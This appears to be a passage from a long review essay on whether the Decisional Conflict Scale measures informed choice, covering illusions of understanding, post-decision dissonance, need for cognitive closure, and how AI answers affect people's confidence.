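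People seem to judge their understanding somewhat better just after reading something. Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Informed Consent*, had 275 Romanian adults read a consent scenario for a diagnostic procedure and then answer eight questions about it. How well they thought they understood it correlated modestly with their scores (0.35), though an average score of 6.8 out of 8 left little room for a stronger correlation. People who said they would sign the form scored no better than people who said they would not. In *An interactive, online decision aid assessing patient goals and preferences*, the heart valve study described earlier, the correlation likewise appeared only after patients had used the aid and seen a clinician.

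In *Perceived versus actual understanding of combination therapies and biomarker-driven treatment*, Fricke, Garau and colleagues (2026) surveyed European cancer patients and some survivors and carers. Among the 985 who answered both questions, 25.8% felt they had received enough information about their treatment options even though their oncologist had never mentioned combining treatments. If the two answers had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 32%, so people who felt informed were somewhat more likely to have been told. But these questions didn't test knowledge, and combined treatment may have been unsuitable for some of these patients. More worryingly, 195 people could name a benefit of combined treatment but no harm, and only 55 could do the reverse.

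Part of the reason these relationships look weak is that the measures are rough. A handful of questions can't capture everything a person knows, and random error in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rating × reliability of the test)

If the true correlation were 0.5, and the reliability were 0.6 for the rating and 0.5 for the test, the observed correlation would be only 0.27. So feeling informed may be more closely related to knowledge than these studies suggest. This doesn't help clinicians much, though, because a patient's answer to a single question contains the same measurement error.

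### Why people misjudge what they know

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they can explain more than they can, which they called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they tested this. People rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a zipper or a can opener. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them work, and afterwards rated their understanding lower.

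One possible reason is that they had first answered an easier question. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts work. Similarly, a patient who knows what will happen on the day of his operation might say he understands the operation.

Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their knowledge of facts, such as national capitals, less than their understanding of mechanisms. The informed subscale of the DCS is mostly about facts, so the illusion may affect it less. The illusion could matter more if Martin were asked whether he understands monitoring, since he might know how often he will be tested but be unable to explain which result would lead to treatment, or why.

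Information that is easy to take in (psychologists call this ease fluency) can also seem better understood than it is. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* warns that watching someone explain a topic can make people overestimate how much they understand, and suggests that moving pictures may add to the effect. This could apply to decision aids, many of which are videos. But material that is easy to follow can also teach people more. Feldman-Stewart and colleagues describe a trial of an aid for patients with low literacy. The aid gave less information than the standard material, in simpler language and with pictures, and patients who received it knew more and felt more informed.

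People also have trouble noticing what they haven't been told. Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024), in *The illusion of information adequacy*, gave 1,261 people a hypothetical scenario with either all the relevant information or about half of it. Paul's case fits their argument that people rarely consider what they might be missing, and so assume that what they have is enough.

Some apparent overconfidence is a statistical artifact. The lowest scorers on a test include some people who guessed unluckily, so even a fair estimate of their own knowledge will look too high. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* notes that this explains part of the well-known finding that non-experts overestimate their abilities, though researchers disagree about how much. It also suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system.

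Clinicians can correct for some of this by asking patients to explain the options in their own words, a technique called teach-back, which Fricke and colleagues recommend. This would expose a shallow explanation, but the clinician would catch an omission only if they knew what a full answer should include.

### A values exercise that did not make people feel clearer

In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid* (2024), Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues tested whether an exercise can help people choose by their values. They recruited 282 Dutch people with current or past cancer other than lung cancer. Participants imagined having early lung cancer and choosing between surgery and precisely targeted radiotherapy, which offered about equal chances of survival. Everyone read the same information. Before choosing, one group did no exercise, a second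 ranked six features of treatment by importance, and a third compared 12 pairs of unnamed treatments.

For example, one treatment in a pair might have several severe side effects but a high certainty of success, and the other almost no side effects but a low certainty of success. Participants marked which they preferred and how strongly. The program used their answers to choose more pairs that they would find hard to decide between, and finally showed them which features had mattered most. This method is called adaptive conjoint analysis.

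| | No exercise | Ranking | Paired comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 99 | 95 | 88 |
| Average DCS score | 20.2 | 20.7 | 24.6 |
| Perceived values clarity (100 = clearest) | 81.6 | 84.7 | 80.8 |

The differences in conflict and clarity were small enough to be due to chance. But people who did the paired comparisons were more likely to prefer the treatment that matched their values, an effect that DCS scores alone would not have shown. Their odds of preferring it were about 2.4 times those of people who did no exercise and 1.9 times those of people who did the ranking (the paper prints the inverse ratios, 0.42 and 0.52).

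Yılmaz and colleagues suggest that values congruence may have reflected people's true clarity better than their own reports did. Participants may have felt clear merely because they had read about the options. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. The researchers decided to measure values congruence only after collecting the data, and they built the measure differently for different groups. For the ranking and no-exercise groups, they predicted each person's treatment from the feature ranked most important, or the second most important if survival ranked first. The no-exercise group did this ranking only after stating a preference. For the third group, they used the feature that ranked highest in the paired comparisons.

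The second method may simply predict preferences better. In every pair, one unnamed treatment stood for radiotherapy and the other for surgery, so people in that group had already chosen 12 times between disguised versions of the two treatments. It would not be surprising if their final preference agreed with those choices. A fairer test would give everyone the same measure of values, separate from the exercise.

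The exercise may also suit some people better than others. Among participants who considered themselves poor with numbers, those who did the paired comparisons reported less conflict than those who did no exercise. The reverse was true among participants who considered themselves good with numbers. This result was exploratory, but it shows how an average of no change could hide opposite effects.

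### Requiring people to pass a test

Some researchers avoid relying on feelings by counting a choice as informed only if the person passes a knowledge test. The best-known measure that does this is the Multidimensional Measure of Informed Choice, which Theresa Marteau and colleagues published in 2001 for screening decisions. According to Sprosen and colleagues, people answer eight multiple-choice questions about the screening test and rate their attitude toward it on four scales, and researchers then record whether they had it. A choice counts as informed if the person has good knowledge and acts in line with their attitude, either by having a screening test they favor or by declining one they don't.

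In their umbrella review, Sprosen and colleagues report three criticisms of this measure: researchers disagree about what score counts as good knowledge, sorting people into two categories may oversimplify their choices, and the measure does not assess whether people deliberated. A further problem is that someone can reach the pass mark while missing the one fact that would have changed their mind. Paul, for example, might answer every question about prostate surgery correctly except the one about impotence.

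Adding deliberation to the criteria for an informed choice can greatly reduce the share of people who meet them. In *Informed choice and routinization of the second-trimester anomaly scan*, Lust, Bronsgeest and colleagues (2023) surveyed 894 pregnant women in the Netherlands who had opted for a routine scan. They used an adapted measure of informed choice that also asked whether the women had weighed the pros and cons. Nearly 90% of the women had good knowledge, but only 54.8% of those the researchers could classify had made an informed choice. Of the 376 who had not, 290 met every criterion except deliberation. Without that criterion, about 90% would have been classified as making an informed choice.

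The DCS would not have identified these women. The median score was 12.5 for those who made an informed choice and 18.8 for those who did not, both well below 25. Both groups had a median of 8.3 on the uncertainty subscale. This resembles what Janis and Mann called unconflicted change, in which people take the obvious option without much thought. However, deliberation was also self-reported, and some women may have had good reason not to deliberate again. Lust and colleagues note that 62% had given birth before, so many could have thought the matter through in an earlier pregnancy.

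Measures like this can also reveal the limits of an aid that appears successful. In *A dynamic web-based decision aid to improve informed choice*, an Italian trial on breast screening, 43.9% of women who received the aid made an informed choice, compared with 36.9% who received a standard brochure. Decisional conflict was also lower with the aid, yet most women in both groups did not make an informed choice. Only 38.3% of those with the aid were aware of overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

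Few studies measure everything needed to say whether a choice was informed. In an older review that Sprosen and colleagues cover, 27% of studies of values congruence also measured knowledge, and 4% reported whether the decision was informed overall. In an updated review, these figures were 49% and 20%. Sprosen and colleagues recommend that researchers use validated measures that go beyond knowledge instead of inventing new ones.

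### Does feeling informed matter anyway?

Schumacher and colleagues argue that feeling informed is a worthwhile result even when patients' knowledge doesn't increase. They say that patients need power as well as knowledge to take part in a decision, and that this power includes confidence in what they know. A woman who feels informed may speak up when she would otherwise defer to her surgeon. They call the improvement in their trial "a significant first step", particularly because it depended little on race, education or income.

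The argument is plausible, but someone who feels informed may instead see no need to ask questions. Sepucha and Fagerlin's team warned in 2008 that people who misjudge their knowledge may miss chances to learn more. In Schumacher's trial, women without a college degree scored about 6 points lower on the knowledge test than women with one, but did not feel less informed. Confidence would help close that gap if it led them to question their surgeons, but if it led them to stop asking, the gap would remain and they would be less likely to notice it. Researchers could test which happens by recording consultations and counting the questions patients ask.

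Feeling better informed most clearly benefits patients who know more than they think. A woman who understands both operations but doubts that she does might put off a decision she is ready to make, or hand it to someone who knows less about what she wants. Reassuring her that she has understood would correct her mistake, but the same reassurance would reinforce Paul's mistaken belief that he understands.

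## Does the score fall simply because the choice has been made?

The score probably falls partly because the choice has been made. People tend to like an option more once they have chosen it, and several DCS items measure how they feel about their choice. A score can therefore improve after a decision even if the person has learned nothing new. But scores don't always fall after people decide, and many studies don't report whether patients completed the scale before or after deciding.

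In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed an explanation based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts and actions are inconsistent. Once Martin has chosen monitoring, its drawbacks and the advantages of surgery conflict with his choice. He can ease the discomfort by coming to like monitoring more and surgery less, which psychologists call post-decision dissonance reduction. Bolstering can do the same for someone who has not yet chosen.

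### Toasters, horses and games of chance

In 1956 Jack Brehm asked 225 women at the University of Minnesota to rate eight products. He then let each woman choose one of two of the products as payment and asked her to rate all eight again. The women tended to rate the product they had chosen higher than before and the one they had rejected lower. The change was larger when their first ratings of the two products were close, which fits Festinger's theory because a close choice means giving up more.

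Knox and Inkster (1968) measured certainty more directly. At a Canadian racetrack, they asked 69 people who were about to place a two-dollar bet, and 72 others who had just placed one, to rate their horse's chances from 1 to 7. The median was 3.48 before betting and 4.81 after. The horse's real chances had not changed, as Robert Cialdini points out in a passage quoted in *More On Cognitive Dissonance and Markets* (DePalma, 2007).

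Knox and Inkster asked different people before and after the bet, so some of the difference could have come from bettors who lost faith in their horse and switched at the last moment. The time between was so short that switching is unlikely to explain much of it. *Postdecision Dissonance at the Fair* (Walker, Arrowood and Younger, 1977) reports the same pattern among visitors to the Canadian National Exhibition who were interviewed just before or just after committing to play a game of chance.

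### A flaw in Brehm's design

Chen and Risen, in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), showed that Brehm's design can produce his result even if nobody's preferences change, because ratings are an imperfect measure of what people like. Suppose a woman rates two lamps 7 out of 10, but if she rated them many times, the first would average 6.5 and the second 7.5. She will probably choose the second lamp, and she will probably rate it higher next time. If 70% of people like her choose the second lamp, the chosen lamp will be ahead by an average of 0.4 points when they rate the lamps again (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 1), although everyone likes both lamps as much as before.

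Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, confirmed this with a computer simulation in which preferences never changed. The simulation also produced a larger effect for close choices, so that part of Brehm's result is not good evidence of dissonance either.

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked students to rank 15 art prints twice and to choose between the prints they had ranked seventh and ninth the first time. Half the students chose before the second ranking and half chose after it. Those who chose after it did not know a choice was coming, so the choice could not have affected how they ranked the prints. The table shows how many places the chosen print rose plus how many places the rejected one fell.

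| | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second experiment (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

The prints moved apart even among students who had not yet chosen, as the objection predicts. In the first experiment, the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance. In the second, students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the shift was about twice as large among those who chose first, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = .06).

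Later experiments suggest that choosing does change preferences, but less than psychologists had thought. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Sharot and colleagues asked people to choose between vacation destinations that supposedly flashed on a screen too briefly to read. The screen actually showed nonsense letters, so the choices could not reflect what people already liked. Afterward, people still gave higher ratings to the destinations they thought they had chosen, but not to those a computer had chosen for them.

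Izuma and Murayama pooled four studies that dealt with the flaw and found an average effect of 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.61 in an earlier analysis of the traditional design. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) pooled 43 such studies with 2,191 participants and found an effect of 0.40 (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), with no sign that unpublished studies with null results explained it. *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* (Alós-Ferrer and Shi) identified an error in Chen and Risen's mathematical proof, although a version of the proof could be saved. The experiments with art prints do not depend on the proof.

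The main evidence against an effect comes from *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021), a large experiment with real money. Participants first chose between a target lottery and one that was obviously better or obviously worse. This let the researchers randomly assign who would choose the target. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery. Those who had chosen the target were no more likely to choose it this time than those who had rejected it. But nobody has to justify turning down an obviously worse lottery, whereas patients give up something they value whichever treatment they choose, so the experiment is weak evidence about them.

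### Which DCS items are most exposed

The effective decision subscale is the most vulnerable to self-justification, because someone who has come to like the chosen option more will find it easier to agree with all four items, such as the one about being satisfied with the decision.

These items would lower the score after a decision even without dissonance, because they make little sense beforehand. A patient who has not decided might reasonably answer "neither agree nor disagree" to a statement about being satisfied with his decision. If he answers all four items that way, they add 12.5 points to his total. If he later makes a choice and answers "agree" to all four, they add 6.25. His score has then fallen by 6.25 points because he now has a decision to describe. That drop is nearly as large as the average benefit of a decision aid in Cochrane's 2017 analysis (7.2 points). If he then talks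 himself into strong agreement, his score falls by another 6.25.

The uncertainty items are also vulnerable to this effect, because "I feel sure about what to choose" is close to the question Knox and Inkster asked their bettors. The informed items should be less affected, though a person defending a choice may also want to think it was well informed.

O'Connor found that people who had made a decision scored lower than people who were putting it off, which is one of the main arguments for the scale's validity. Conflict may have caused the delay, but making the decision may also have lowered the conflict, which complicates that argument.

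### Scores before and after decisions

Dissonance theory predicts that scores should fall once people commit to a choice. Garvelink, Boland, Klein and colleagues (2019), in *Decisional Conflict Scale Findings among Patients and Surrogates Making Health Decisions*, reviewed 253 studies and found that, overall, scores were highest at the outset and lower after decisions. But among people who had no decision support, scores tended to rise shortly after the decision, to above 37.4. Among people who had support, scores fell at first and then rose or stayed the same after six months or more.

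The rise without support is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Perhaps people briefly regret a choice before they begin to justify it. *When Flexibility Is Stable* describes an experiment by Walster in which people chose between jobs. Their ratings had not changed immediately afterward. They liked the chosen job less than before after 4 minutes and more after 15 minutes, but the change had disappeared after 90 minutes. In a similar experiment with books, however, people's preference for the chosen book increased immediately and lasted at least half an hour.

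These intervals are much shorter than those in most clinical studies, so they can't explain the pattern that Garvelink and colleagues found. They do suggest that a researcher could get different answers by asking a few minutes earlier or later. The rise may simply reflect differences between the many studies in the review, because those that measured conflict soon after an unsupported decision may have involved harder decisions.

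Readers often can't tell whether a low score reflects a choice already made. The companion review, *Decisional Conflict Scale Use over 20 Years* (2019), covered 394 articles and found that most of the studies did not report when in the decision-making process they had measured conflict, which it concluded makes the scores hard to interpret. The omission is serious because 59% of the studies used the scale to evaluate decision support. If such a study reports an average score of 15 without the timing, the patients may have been ready to choose, or they may have chosen weeks earlier and got used to their choice.

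### A 47-point fall without a decision aid

A recent trial in Singapore shows how far scores can fall without a decision aid. In *Evaluation of a Decision Aid in Kidney Care Counseling for Older Adults*, Ozdemir, Choong and colleagues (2026) studied patients aged 70 or older with kidney failure, who could choose dialysis or conservative management, which treats symptoms without dialysis. For people over 75, dialysis offers little survival advantage. Everyone had a 45-minute session with a counselor, and one group also used a web-based decision aid during it. Patients completed the DCS before and after counseling.

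| | Usual counseling | Counseling with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 52 | 23 |
| DCS score before | 56.6 | 43.5 |
| DCS score after | 9.9 | 9.4 |
| Change in the informed subscale | −61 | −47 |
| Change in the uncertainty subscale | −67 | −33 |

Scores fell by 34 points among patients who used the aid and by 47 points among those who did not. After statistical adjustment, the aid made no difference to the total score (−0.05 points, 95% confidence interval −2.57 to 2.47). If the researchers had studied only the patients who used the aid, they could have credited it with the 34-point fall. Both groups finished with such low scores that there was little room for the aid to lower them further.

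Counseling may have helped these patients by explaining their illness and giving them someone to ask. They may also have felt relieved to have settled on a treatment by the end of the session. The trial can't separate these effects, because patients answered the second questionnaire after all of them.

The fall under usual counseling is only partly reassuring. The standard materials compared types of dialysis and transplants but left out conservative management, and patients who received them still felt much better informed afterward. Many of these patients became aware of conservative management, perhaps because counselors mentioned it, but awareness increased more with the aid (83% against 69%). Patients who used the aid were also less likely to start dialysis within six months (odds ratio 0.21, 95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.99). So the aid may have changed what patients knew and did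 without changing their total DCS score.

After adjustment, patients who used the aid scored 6.5 points higher on the uncertainty subscale. Ozdemir and colleagues suggest that the aid made the decision harder by adding a fundamentally different option, while the other patients may have concentrated on choosing a type of dialysis. This is plausible, and it would mean that a good aid left people less sure. But the evidence is weak. Before adjustment, uncertainty was 8.7 points lower with the aid, though this could have been chance. The trial was not randomized, the groups started 13 points apart, and the researchers recruited the aid group more than a year after the other one. They had also planned for 104 participants in each group.

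The patients' caregivers, by contrast, had total scores that fell by about 4.5 points more with the aid than without it. Ozdemir and colleagues think this may be because caregivers were younger, healthier and better educated, and so could take in the extra option more easily.

### Conflict or regret?

The timing problem also affects studies that link decisional conflict with regret. On the Decision Regret Scale, people report whether "it was the right decision" and whether they would make the same choice again. On the DCS, they report whether they are satisfied with their decision and expect to stick with it. A patient who completes both after treatment is partly answering the same questions twice.

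In *Latent Profiles of Decision Regret and Associated Factors Among Patients*, each additional 10 points on the DCS was associated with a 5.3-percentage-point higher probability of high regret. That study used a different regret questionnaire, but patients completed both scales up to three months after a device was placed in a vein. The researchers say the DCS scores reflect conflict the patients still felt at that point, not a memory of how they had felt while deciding. By then, still feeling conflicted is hard to distinguish from regret. The researchers recommend measuring conflict before the decision and regret later.

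In *More primary care patients regret health decisions if they experienced decisional conflict*, patients completed the two questionnaires two weeks apart. Of those who had scored 25 or more on the DCS, 22% had moderate to strong regret, compared with 9% of the others. But patients completed the DCS after making the decision, so even with the two-week gap, those who had quickly justified their choice to themselves could have scored low on both questionnaires.

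### Separating thought from self-justification

The simplest improvement is to measure conflict after people have used an aid but before they commit to a choice, which would mean leaving out the effective decision items. Measuring at that point would not remove every distortion, because people can also change their views of the options while still choosing, as in the coherence shifting described above.

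Researchers should also measure both groups in a trial at the same point in the decision, but giving everyone the questionnaire on the same day may not ensure this. Suppose people who have decided average 20 on the DCS and people who haven't average 40, whether or not they used an aid. If the aid only gets people to decide sooner, 80% of the aid group might have decided by the day of the questionnaire, compared with 50% of the usual care group. The averages would then be 24 and 30, and the aid would appear to lower conflict by 6 points.

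Reporting decided and undecided people separately would reveal this, because the scores within each category would be the same in both groups. But separate reporting can mislead too. For example, there might be 50 decided patients who average 20 and 50 undecided patients who average 40. An aid then prompts 30 of the undecided patients to decide. Those 30 average 30, and nobody's score changes. The average rises from 20 to about 24 among decided patients and from 40 to 55 among undecided patients, so the aid looks harmful in both categories. Chen and Risen made a similar objection to Brehm, that sorting people by what they chose can create a difference that the choice did not cause. Researchers should therefore also report the overall average and the proportion who have decided.

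To help show when the score falls, researchers could give the scale before the decision aid, after the aid, just after the choice and some months later. Commitment can't explain a fall between the first two measurements, but it probably explains a fall between the second and third if the person learned nothing in between. By the fourth, patients know more about how the treatment is going, so their answers partly reflect the outcome.

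A stronger test would combine Knox and Inkster's comparison with random assignment. After everyone had used the aid, researchers would randomly assign half to complete the questionnaire just before recording a binding choice and half just after. Any average difference beyond chance would be due to committing. Chen and Risen's objection would not apply, because the researchers would count everyone regardless of what they chose.

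This would show how much of a fall in the score comes from commitment, but the rest would not necessarily come from careful thought. Paul was sure about surgery before he signed anything, so he would score low in either half.

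## Why do some people settle on an answer too early?

Paul was sure about surgery within five minutes, before committing to it could have affected how he felt. His adviser's confidence may explain this, but so may his temperament, because some people dislike being undecided much more than others do. The need for cognitive closure is psychologists' term for the desire for a definite answer over continued uncertainty. People with a strong need may feel sure after very little thought, while those with a weak one may still feel torn after weeks of thinking. If so, a certainty scale partly measures the respondent's temperament.

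### Seizing and freezing

The psychologist Arie Kruglanski described the need for closure as a desire for "an answer on a given topic, any answer", in preference to confusion and ambiguity. *Motivated closing of the mind* (Kruglanski and Webster, 1996) describes two effects of this need. People want an answer as soon as possible to end the discomfort of not knowing, so they take up the first one that seems adequate ("seizing"). They then want to keep it so that the discomfort doesn't return, and they resist anything that might reopen the question ("freezing").

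Paul seized on surgery when his adviser recommended it. If a nurse then told him about the risk of impotence, freezing might lead him to dismiss it. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier studies in which people with a strong need for closure resisted new information once they had formed a judgment, and had more trouble remembering facts that did not fit it. The theory implies that Paul would be easy to lead before he had an answer and hard to correct afterward.

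People with a strong need for an answer do not always stop searching early. They may search hard if they have not yet found an acceptable one, and the research that Nahar and colleagues cite found that people who were already confident searched less.

The need for closure also varies from moment to moment. Sheveland (2012), in *A Source for All Seasons?*, lists noise, time pressure, mental fatigue and the promise of a more enjoyable task afterward as conditions that raise it. People want closure less when they will have to justify their judgment or fear being wrong. A tired patient in a noisy clinic, whose doctor has three minutes left, may therefore badly want an answer, whatever his temperament.

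### The Need for Closure Scale

Webster and Kruglanski's *Individual differences in need for cognitive closure* (1994) introduced a 42-item questionnaire that measures five facets of the need for closure as a lasting trait. The example items below are from a later 15-item version, available in full in *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from more than 2,000 people.

| Facet | Example item |
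|---|---|
| Preference for order | "I enjoy having a clear and structured mode of life." |
| Preference for predictability | "I dislike unpredictable situations." |
| Decisiveness | "When I have made a decision, I feel relieved." |
| Discomfort with ambiguity | "I don't like situations that are uncertain." |
| Closed-mindedness | "I do not usually consult many different opinions before forming my own view." |

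People rate how far they agree with each item, and their score is the average.

Researchers soon disagreed about whether decisiveness belongs with the other four facets. In 1997 Neuberg, Judice and West found that answers to the decisiveness items were unrelated to answers about the other facets. They suggested that the decisiveness items measured seizing and the other items measured freezing. Kruglanski and his colleagues rejected this, and the argument went on for years.

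Arne Roets and Alain Van Hiel offered a better explanation, that the original decisiveness items measured whether people *could* decide quickly, not whether they wanted to. A person can badly want an answer and be unable to settle on one. They replaced the seven original items with six about wanting to decide. In their 2007 studies, the new items predicted seizing even after the researchers controlled for people's ability to decide, while the old ones did not. The revised 41-item scale also came closer to measuring one thing, and Kruglanski's own group later called it an improvement.

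Roets and Van Hiel shortened the scale to 15 items in 2011. In *Item selection and validation of a brief, 15-item version*, they pooled answers from 1,584 people and kept the three items from each facet most closely related to the whole scale. The short version correlated with other traits, such as authoritarianism, almost exactly as the long one did. When 93 people took the scale twice, a month apart, their short scores correlated at 0.79 and their full scores at 0.87, so the need for closure looks fairly stable. But Roets and Van Hiel chose and tested the items using the same people, all of whom had answered the full questionnaire, which may make the short version look slightly better than it is. They also warn against using it to score the facets separately.

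### Surer after considering less

Mayseless and Kruglanski's *What makes you so sure?* (1987) reports three experiments on what they then called the need for structure. The first tested how fear of being wrong affected people's confidence as they tried to identify things shown very briefly and received more information. The second added the need for structure. When this need was high, people were more confident at the start, and new information changed their confidence more. In the third, people had to work out what an object was, and they thought of fewer possibilities when the need was high. Fear of being wrong had the opposite effects, making people less confident and leading them to think of more possibilities.

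This fits the idea that people become sure partly because they have thought of few alternatives. But the findings on confidence and on the number of possibilities come from separate experiments, so the link between them is an inference.

Stress can also lead people to settle on an answer too early. In 1987 the psychologist Giora Keinan gave 101 students decision problems on a computer. Some worked under stress they could control, some under stress they could not, and some under none. The students under stress were more likely to answer before considering all the alternatives, and they went through the alternatives less systematically. Whether they could control the stress made no difference. How students went through the alternatives was related to whether they got the answer right.

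The students had no time limit, so they could have looked at everything. Their behavior resembles what Janis and Mann called hypervigilance. Stress may have made them want closure, or it may simply have made it harder to concentrate. The problems had correct answers, so the experiment can't show how much a stressed patient loses by stopping early on a preference-sensitive decision.

### What temperament does to a certainty score

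A person with a strong need for closure could get a low DCS score after five minutes with a confident adviser. Martin was still torn after a careful week and scored 75 on the uncertainty subscale, perhaps partly because his need for closure is weak. Someone with a stronger need might have done the same reading, noticed a slight advantage for monitoring and felt sure.

The effect could also go the other way. The closure items measure whether people dislike uncertainty, while the DCS measures whether they feel it now. Someone who hates uncertainty may find a decision unusually hard and report more conflict than other people before choosing, but less after seizing on an option. A study that mixed people who had decided with people who hadn't might find no correlation, even though temperament was affecting everyone's score. If people with a strong need for closure feel especially relieved once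 they have decided, their scores should also fall the most when they commit to a choice.

Patients differ in their ability to decide as well as in how much they want to. If two patients want an answer equally badly, the one who finds it harder to settle on one will stay in conflict for longer.

Studies that measured need for closure or indecisiveness alongside the DCS are hard to find, so nobody can say how much of the score reflects temperament. *A vignette study of option refusal and decision deferral* comes fairly close. It measured both traits, using the Melbourne questionnaire's procrastination scale for indecisiveness, but treated them as possible reasons why people put off decisions, not why they report conflict.

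Temperament is more of a problem when people choose for themselves whether to use a decision aid than in a large randomized trial, where randomization should spread people with strong and weak needs for closure evenly between the groups. Suppose that people with a strong need average 15 on the DCS, people with a weak need average 30, and the aid has no effect on either. If 70% of those who use the aid have a strong need, compared with 30% of those who don't, the averages will be 19.5 and 25.5, and the aid will appear to lower conflict by 6 points.

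Random assignment also doesn't help if the groups answer the questionnaire in different settings. Noise and hurry in a crowded waiting room, for example, could make one group keener to settle on an answer than a group filling it in at home. Researchers could avoid this by keeping the setting the same, and could learn how much the trait matters by giving everyone the 15-item scale at the start.

### The appeal of one quick answer

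An AI assistant can answer almost any question at once, so a person who dislikes uncertainty can get an answer without comparing sources. They can then ask for more reasons in favor of that answer and never hear the case against it. This could plausibly explain why an assistant might appeal to people with a strong need for closure, but there is very little evidence for it. The experiment by Nahar and colleagues seems to be the only one that has measured need for closure among people using AI.

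Researchers asked 599 American adults six questions about their need for closure and then showed them AI responses to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. In one group, half the responses were correct and half were false. In the others, the AI also declined to answer two or four of the questions, sometimes giving a reason.

| | Weak need for closure | Strong need for closure |
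|---|---|---|
| How much more accurate people rated correct answers than false ones (five-point scale) | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| How much more satisfied they were with an answer than with a refusal | 1.96 | 1.93 |

People with a strong need were worse at telling correct answers from false ones. They also rated the AI that never refused 0.41 points higher overall, on a five-point scale, than the ones that sometimes did, while people with an average or weak need showed no clear preference. People with a strong need did not dislike individual refusals more than others did, although Nahar and colleagues had also expected this. In every group that encountered refusals, people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

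The experiment offers only partial support for the idea that people with a high need for closure are drawn to AI systems that always answer. Participants had nothing to decide and could not ask for more information, so the experiment doesn't show whether such people stop searching sooner when they use AI. None of the six closure items was about predictability and only one was about decisiveness, so they may be a poor measure of the urge to seize on an answer quickly. Roets and Van Hiel had warned that results are hard to compare when researchers select different items.

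Sheveland studied people's preference for all-purpose authorities, such as a parent they consult about everything, over specialists. An assistant that answers questions about both cancer and car repairs is also an all-purpose source, although these studies date from 2012. As she predicted, people with a strong need for closure relied on fewer sources. One measure of unconscious liking suggested that they preferred all-purpose sources, but they did not say so when asked, and in three studies they relied more on specialists. A person who wants closure may therefore be content with a single source without wanting it to be a general assistant.

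Researchers know more about a different trait, buck-passing, which is a preference for leaving decisions to others. In *Passing the Buck to AI*, Mei, Pang and colleagues (2025) asked 810 volunteers to judge whether statements about food were facts or myths, and let them choose whether to see ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. Those who scored higher on the Melbourne questionnaire's buck-passing scale were more likely to look at the verdict, spent less time on the explanation and said they relied on ChatGPT more. Those who scored higher on vigilance spent longer on the explanation. This is evidence that the questionnaire predicts behavior, but time on a page is only a rough sign of how carefully someone reads.

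Temperament may also matter less than whether an answer is available. In Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro's (2026) *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, people faced six difficult questions about details in films and could always decline to answer. In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined 36% of the time, and those who could consult it declined 6%. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. Because so few people with AI declined, differences in temperament could have had little effect on whether someone answered.

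In two of the experiments, a penalty for wrong answers increased how often people with AI declined to answer, from 2% to 8% in one and from 1% to 7% in the other. This fits Kruglanski's theory, which predicts that people should want closure less when mistakes have worse consequences, but the change is small compared with the effect of the AI.

### When stopping early is sensible

People have to stop thinking at some point. Kruglanski writes on his web page *The Need for Closure* that without closure we would be "forever suspended in a limbo of non-belief", unable to make any judgment or decision, though he adds that closing our minds also has many bad consequences. Stopping early is often reasonable when little is at stake or when looking further would take a lot of time. Following advice can be reasonable for the same reason. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that deferring to good AI advice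 is sensible, which is why they chose questions that their AI usually got wrong.

A rough way to decide whether to continue is to compare the cost of looking further with what it is likely to gain:

expected gain = chance of changing one's mind × how much better the new choice would be

Suppose another hour of reading reviews has a 10% chance of leading someone to a kettle worth $20 more to them. The expected gain is $2, so they may as well buy the one they have already found. An hour of reading about prostate surgery might also have a 10% chance of changing Paul's mind, but it could spare him an operation that left him impotent, which makes it well worth an hour. But Paul doesn't know about the risk, so he can't make this comparison properly, and he may feel just as ready to stop as the person buying a kettle.

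Martin could also make the opposite mistake and deliberate for too long. If surgery and monitoring are about equally good for him, another month of reading probably won't lead him to a better choice. A stronger need for closure would spare him that month of worry.

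## Do AI answers make people surer without making them more accurate?

They often do. In several experiments, access to an AI system made people more confident even when its answers were wrong, but more accurate only when its answers were right. Researchers can show this only for questions with right answers, such as logic puzzles, not for preference-sensitive decisions.

Most of these experiments used models released between 2022 and 2024, which made many more mistakes than current models. The experiments' accuracy figures are therefore out of date, but their findings about confidence may still hold.

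### Longer explanations

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people in the United States to read an AI system's answers and explanations and estimate how likely each answer was to be correct. GPT-3.5 (2022) and PaLM 2 (2023) answered the multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o (2024) answered the trivia questions. Most participants knew too little about the multiple-choice subjects to check the answers themselves.

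On those questions, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random wrong one, they rated the correct one higher only about 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the correct answer higher 75% to 78% of the time. Those probabilities therefore contained some information about which answers were doubtful that the models' explanations did not convey.

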